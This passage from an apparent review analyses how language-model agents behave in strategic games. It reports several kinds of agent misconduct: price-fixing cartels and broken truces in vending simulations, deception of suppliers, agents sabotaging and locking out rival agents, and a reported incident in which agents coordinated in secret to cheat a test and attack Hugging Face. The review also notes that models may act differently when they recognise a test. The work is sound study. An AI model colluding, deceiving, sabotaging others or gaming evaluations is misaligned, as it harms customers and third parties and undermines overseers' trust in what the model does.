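The study measures how pricing software affected what real customers paid, which no laboratory market can do. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and they couldn't see what it was set to achieve. Two stations might have bought software from the same supplier, for example, or managers might have changed its settings after seeing how a rival reacted. The programs were not language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

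### Price agreements among language models

Language models can also write to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers paying the same wholesale price. Each agent was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

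Without any channel for communicating, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. It may be, because a seller has no reason to cut its price if rivals will match the cut immediately. But sellers in fierce competition also end up with identical prices, close to cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost the matched prices were, or how many times it ran the game.

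The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that every model tested in a simulated auction used a message channel to form a cartel, although no prompt suggested it. Some agents took turns making the profitable trades, which is one way to share gains that are hard to split in a single round.

The longest series of such tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run simulated vending machines at the same location, buy stock from suppliers and can email one another. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel, and the price of water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one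 of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and that it also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

### A broken agreement

In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

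Suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each of the three sellers serves a third of the customers and earns about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent serves everyone and earns 64 cents. If the others then match its price, all three earn about 21 cents, so the cheat earns almost as much as it did under the original agreement. Matching a price cut is therefore a very weak punishment unless the others do it before the cheat has sold much.

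Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same test, that Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

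Opus was no more reliable than Sol. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus broke 11 truces during the tests, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. These counts don't show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that joins more truces has more to break. Opus also noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed minimum prices and ways to divide up products.

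The goal the agents were given may explain some of the betrayals. In Сизов's account, the task was to earn more money than the other models. An agent can get ahead by undercutting the others, but not by joining a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where most models always defected when told to outscore the other agent. A business usually wants profit rather than a lead over its rivals, so agents working for real businesses might keep cartel agreements longer, which would be worse for customers.

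Newer models did not collude in the four games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of them and finished with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than either rival. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Four games are too few to show that collusion has become rare, and a test for cartels alone would have missed the deception.

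### Agents whose tasks conflict

Agents can also come into conflict because their owners gave them incompatible instructions. Anthropic says it saw this kind of behaviour in real use, though it gives no details, and built an experiment around it. In the experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None had any information about the others at first.

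Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents stopped one another's processes, locked one another out and disguised their own work. This resembles the security dilemma, except that the agents' goals were incompatible, so reassurance alone couldn't have satisfied all three.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But the more capable models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

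Some Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. This is close to the idea of simulating a conflict and honouring the result. One agent thought about how to choose measures that looked neutral but would favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set, so the agreement ended the conflict but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

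In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Similar agents tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so a habit that would be harmless in one agent can overwhelm a shared service. Similarity didn't ensure cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, where Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

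### Agents that gave up their own chances

Cooperation went much further in a real incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI systems, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a large number of agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

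Many of the agents' experiments could help the group only if one agent risked its own result. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents recruited others to end their own runs early so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. METR published its findings in August, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) drew new attention to them in November.

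One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget for its task. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part and then tried to postpone. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The second agent appears to have agreed, although METR isn't sure it went through with the experiment.

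Both agents believed that they had already seen something that would disqualify them, so they were giving up much less than it seems. Suppose an experiment would raise 200 other agents' chances of success by one percentage point each, or two extra successes on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success would give up that chance for the experiment only if it valued another agent's success at least a quarter as much as its own. If it thought its chance was 1%, valuing another's success one two-hundredth as much would be enough.

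But the agents were probably wrong about being disqualified. METR's understanding is that OpenAI didn't run the check they feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting an answer they already had. Their written reasoning shows that they thought they had little to lose, but anyone who saw only the results would conclude that they had thrown away the group's certain success. Observers of deployed agents often won't have written reasoning to consult, and even this record may be incomplete.

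Not every agent was willing to take the risk. The agent that had first suggested a particular kind of experiment prepared to run one, but cancelled it after deciding that the risk to its own score outweighed the small benefit. Still, METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

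The agents also could not be sure who they were dealing with, whereas repeated-game theory usually assumes that players know. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys for checking signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

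i24NEWS gives three possible explanations for the sacrifices from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the models agreeable and so easy to persuade, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have trained them in groups that shared a reward. The incident can't settle which is right. There was no comparison group of agents with the same tasks but no pressure from others, or of agents that still expected to succeed. Many of the agents were also copies of the same model, so their generosity is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger's agent.

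### Evidence from deployed agents

Almost all of these language-model results come from simulations and tests. There is very little public evidence about deployed agents that deal with one another. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by language models, but they served people in offices and did not compete with a rival's agent. Companies that use negotiating agents have little reason to publish the agents' conversations, especially when a deal failed or an agent behaved badly.

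There is no well-documented public case of one deployed AI agent threatening another. This is only weak evidence that such threats are rare, since few people outside the companies involved could see them. Even in the simulations, the published accounts show agents harming one another more often than threatening to. Sol's demand that management punish Opus wasn't a threat, because it gave Opus no way to avoid the punishment. The agents with conflicting tasks mostly sabotaged each other without warning.

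Records of real negotiations could show how often agents make threats when no researcher has chosen their instructions or their opponents. To judge whether the threats worked, researchers would need comparable cases without threats, as with Payne's tournament. They would also rarely know what each owner stood to gain or lose.

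## How far results about humans carry over to AI agents

Jervis, Schelling and Fearon wrote about people and states, so their models describe AI agents only where the agents resemble the players they had in mind. The table lists six assumptions behind such models and how well current language models fit each one.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Any prediction from payoffs | Often fails when the prompt changes, but may hold better than in people when it doesn't |
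| A stake in the future | Cooperation in repeated games | Holds by instruction only |
| A continuous identity | Trust and retaliation | Holds by instruction only, though a full record could beat human memory |
| Concern for reputation | Cooperation before a known end | Some models act as if they had it |
| Private information | Bluffing, and war between rational sides | Partly fails, because outsiders can study the model |
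| Fear of loss | Deterrence and brinkmanship | Holds mostly by instruction |

### Preferences that change with the prompt

A player with stable preferences should make the same moves when the same game is described differently. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They gave each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona was always a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, but they varied whether it was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

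When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A table or list can't use exactly the same sentences as a paragraph, so wording as well as layout may have contributed to the gaps.

Games against a program that always cooperates help explain the size of the gap. GPT-5.2 earned 2 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. Since defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and almost none with the paragraph. With the list it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, so it defected in about a quarter of rounds. When two copies played each other, this modest tendency to defect was enough to make cooperation collapse, probably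 because each defection provoked others.

Ye and colleagues also changed how the instructions described the game. Moral language raised cooperation compared with game-theory terms or language about risk. Changing the format of the record of past rounds had a much smaller effect, usually under 10 points.

Chupilkin argues that researchers shouldn't expect the same result from every phrasing, because there is no well-defined set of possible prompts to sample from. Instead, he checked that the main pattern in his attack-or-wait game held when he left out any one model. But those checks all used the same wording, so they couldn't detect a swing like GPT-5.2's. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. A researcher exploring an idea could try a few variations, while one advising a government should try many, on several models.

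With a fixed prompt, models can be more consistent than most people would be. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer all 50 times in each of the five situations that Pal and colleagues tested, partly because the researchers chose settings that reduce randomness.

### Games the models have read about

Some of this instability may come from training data, which contain many discussions of famous games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the familiar features of the prisoner's dilemma one at a time. Four older open-weight models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves, answering without written reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

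| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same payoffs, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves also renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as one of the moves was called "Cooperate". The smallest model appeared to understand the game, since it almost always defected, but it no longer defected reliably when that name was removed.

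Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B in none. A model's play in a famous game is therefore poor evidence of how it would play an unfamiliar one.

Newer models depend less on the word "cooperate". Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, and the models they tested still usually opened with cooperation. Models may also recognise the 3, 0, 5 and 1 payoffs, which are famous because Axelrod used them in his tournaments. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also opened with cooperation almost every time under less familiar payoffs, so recognition can't be the whole explanation.

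### A future, a past and a reputation

Unlike a person, a language model in a repeated game has a future only if the prompt describes one, and models differ in how they respond to that description. After exploiting its opponent, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 86% of the time when the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, but only 18% when the chance was 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't adjust at all. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata's team found that GPT-4 defected in every round when told of even a tiny chance that the game would end.

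An agent's memory of its past also has to be supplied to it. In Chupilkin's experiment, the software gave each agent a personal memory by adding a log of its own earlier actions, messages and reasoning to the next prompt. A complete log could give an agent a more accurate memory than any person has. But whoever controls the log can change what the agent remembers, as Liu and colleagues did when they replaced the record of real rounds with invented cooperation.

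Some models behave as though they care about reputation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in their reasoning until the last round, when words such as "strategic" and "defect" replaced them. Affonso compares this to Kreps and colleagues' theory of reputation.

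Another, simpler explanation is that Gemini may have worked out the best reply to some of its opponents, without any concern for what others thought of it. Those opponents were programs such as tit-for-tat, and the best reply to tit-for-tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate nine times and then defect.

### Secrets and fears

In Fearon's first explanation for war, each side hides how much it is willing to risk. Hiding this is harder for an AI agent if opponents can rehearse against the same model, since Pal and colleagues needed only 250 answers to estimate a model's strategy. But Ye and colleagues found that models are sensitive to the prompt, which gives the agent's owner some protection. An opponent who rehearses with a different prompt may learn little about how the agent will behave in the real negotiation.

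Owners can also modify open-weight models. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos set one internal signal in Llama 3 8B to different strengths, the model's probability of cooperating ranged from 0% to 92.5%. An owner who did this secretly would have an agent that behaved quite differently from the public version. The method isn't yet dependable, though. When the researchers derived the signal again from new prompts, they got a different signal that had little effect.

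Fear of loss is more complicated, because it can make an agent yield in chicken but strike first in a security dilemma. In Chupilkin's basic game, 28% of the reasoning entries mentioned dangers such as being attacked first, and this rose to 34% with three agents. Affonso found that 20 of 25 models took very few risks in a group of games that included chicken.

In both experiments the prompt specified which outcomes were bad, so the results don't show that an agent would avoid a disaster its instructions left out. Human leaders fear such disasters without being told to, which may be one reason the models in Lamparth's wargame could be more aggressive than the security experts.

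### The same averages from different behaviour

Groups of AI agents can produce results similar to those of human groups even when the individual agents don't behave like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which players in a network faced a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

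The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid, then chose a version of Llama 4, whose average was closest to the human one, for the rest of the work. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar in both networks. The table shows the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets. In the reshuffled versions, players got new neighbours every round.

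| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Varied | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Varied, reshuffled | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The averages were only roughly similar, and the researchers had chosen the model partly for this similarity. In three of the four versions, the agents were also much more alike than the people were.

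People and agents differed most in how they reacted to their neighbours. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, whereas on the fixed grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to. Among agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random reduced this difference to 25 points, but agents that had just defected still became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did.

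Groups that follow very different rules can have the same average cooperation rate. Suppose that in one group, 40% of players always cooperate and the rest always defect. In another, each player's chance of cooperating is 20% plus half the share of the group that cooperated in the last round. The second group also settles at 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. If unconditional cooperators are then added until they make up a quarter of each group, the original members of the first group still cooperate 40% of the time, while those of the second rise to 52%. A researcher who had matched only the averages could easily mispredict the effect of adding cooperators.

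In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and Wang gave older models the same instructions and payoffs as human participants. According to Pal and colleagues' review, the models shared some human rules of thumb but applied them more rigidly than people did and were less sensitive to context.

### Why a known end led to peace in one experiment and war in another

Affonso reports that 10% to 20% of people in experiments typically still cooperate in a round they know is the last. Results for language models have been more extreme in both directions. In Pal's ten-round games, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Every one of Chupilkin's games with a known end led to an attack.

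| | Pal and colleagues | Chupilkin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | L and R | Attack and do nothing |
| Payoffs | Points that add up over ten rounds | A ranking of outcomes |
| After a defection | The game continues | The game ends |
| Answer | One letter, no explanation | An action, a message and reasoning |

Knowing when the game would end explains little of this contrast for most of the models. GPT-5, which took part in both experiments, attacked in 95% of Chupilkin's basic games, where it didn't know the length, but always cooperated in Pal's games of "at least 10 rounds". Gemini and GPT-5 Mini also usually attacked when they didn't know the length. The rules are a more likely cause, because nobody could retaliate after an attack and the prompt didn't say whether payoffs accumulated.

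Claude's behavior is harder to explain. In Chupilkin's study, Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but it always ended up at war when it was told how long the game would last. The word "attack" can't by itself explain the difference, since both versions used it. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated to the end in Pal's games.

Claude can recognise when defection gives the higher payoff. Pal and colleagues also ran a single-round version, in which Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials. Round ten presents the same choice, but the model has to infer that it is the last round. The prompt includes the length of the interaction, ten rounds, and the current round number. The model has to connect these facts after reading about nine rounds of mutual cooperation, then answer with one letter. GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues set to high reasoning effort, did so. The end may not have mattered to Llama,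 because it also cooperated in all 50 single-round trials.

Chupilkin's agents had more room to plan, because each could write out what the end of the game implied and read its own notes in the next period. The timing of the attacks is consistent with this. Peace lasted beyond the first period in 20 of the 80 games with a known end, and Sonnet played 20 of those 80. Chupilkin doesn't give the timing for each model, but it's plausible that most of the delayed attacks were in Sonnet's games.

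Being able to reason before acting can't explain everything, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering by default, yet it cooperated in Pal's last round. Claude Opus 4.6 could write out its reasoning in Affonso's games and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, although that figure covers several kinds of game. A good test would have Claude play with Pal's payoffs and neutral labels, both with and without written reasoning, but let a defection end the game.

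A test of backward induction works only if the players know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a 15-round game whose prompt gave the current round but not the total number of rounds. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this result with what backward induction predicts, even though the models didn't know which round was the last. A later version corrected the mistake.

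### Whether models know they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real work, and many prompts make the test easy to recognise. Chupilkin tells the model at the start of the prompt that it is in "a repeated strategic game". Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues named the moves after colours to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise, but they also had the agents maximise "ECUs", a standard abbreviation for experimental currency units.

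Such clues appear in every version of an experiment, so they can't easily explain why one version produces more cooperation than another, but they could raise or lower all the results. A model might cooperate to make a good impression, or it might play ruthlessly because nobody can get hurt. The prompt in Touchent's contest described it as an academic game, which could help explain why GPT-5.2 played ruthlessly there, launching a nuclear attack in every English run.

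These experiments provide little evidence on how often models suspect a test. Pal and colleagues' models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't mention any suspicion. Chupilkin sorted his agents' reasoning into four strategic themes and a leftover category, which is probably where any remarks about being tested would be. A more direct approach would be to present the same payoffs once as a game and once as ordinary work for a customer, then compare the model's choices.

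### Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Chupilkin treats his agents' written reasoning as a record of what they considered immediately before choosing, though he warns that it isn't a direct view of their thinking. Even this cautious reading is doubtful, because the prompt lists the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. A model that follows this order has already chosen when it starts to explain. Models such as GPT-5 also reason internally before they answer, but the explanation they then write need not match that reasoning. An agent's earlier explanations could influence its later choices, but most attacks came in the first period, before it had written any.

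Reasoning before answering can change a model's answer. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked it to answer directly, but almost always defected when they let it reason step by step. Their prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so reasoning may simply have led the model to use this hint. They also tested prompts without the hint, but only when the models answered directly.

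They also argue that the size of a late correction inside each network matches how the model plays after reasoning, but their own figures contradict this. Before any reasoning, Llama 3 70B's internal signals favoured cooperation by 82%, the most of the three models they examined, yet after reasoning it defected the most consistently.

In Payne and Alloui-Cros' tournaments, Gemini miscalculated a match's length, and the error also seems to have affected its move. But one case is little evidence of how often reasoning affects moves.

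Even reasoning that influences a choice can leave out an important cause. If changing the layout of a persona shifts an agent's cooperation rate by 76 points, an explanation that mentions only trust or the opponent's record is incomplete. Researchers can check a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. For example, an agent that says it is cooperating because the game is likely to continue should cooperate less when the game is likely to end. Claude Sonnet 4 would fail this test, because it ignored the chance that the game would continue.
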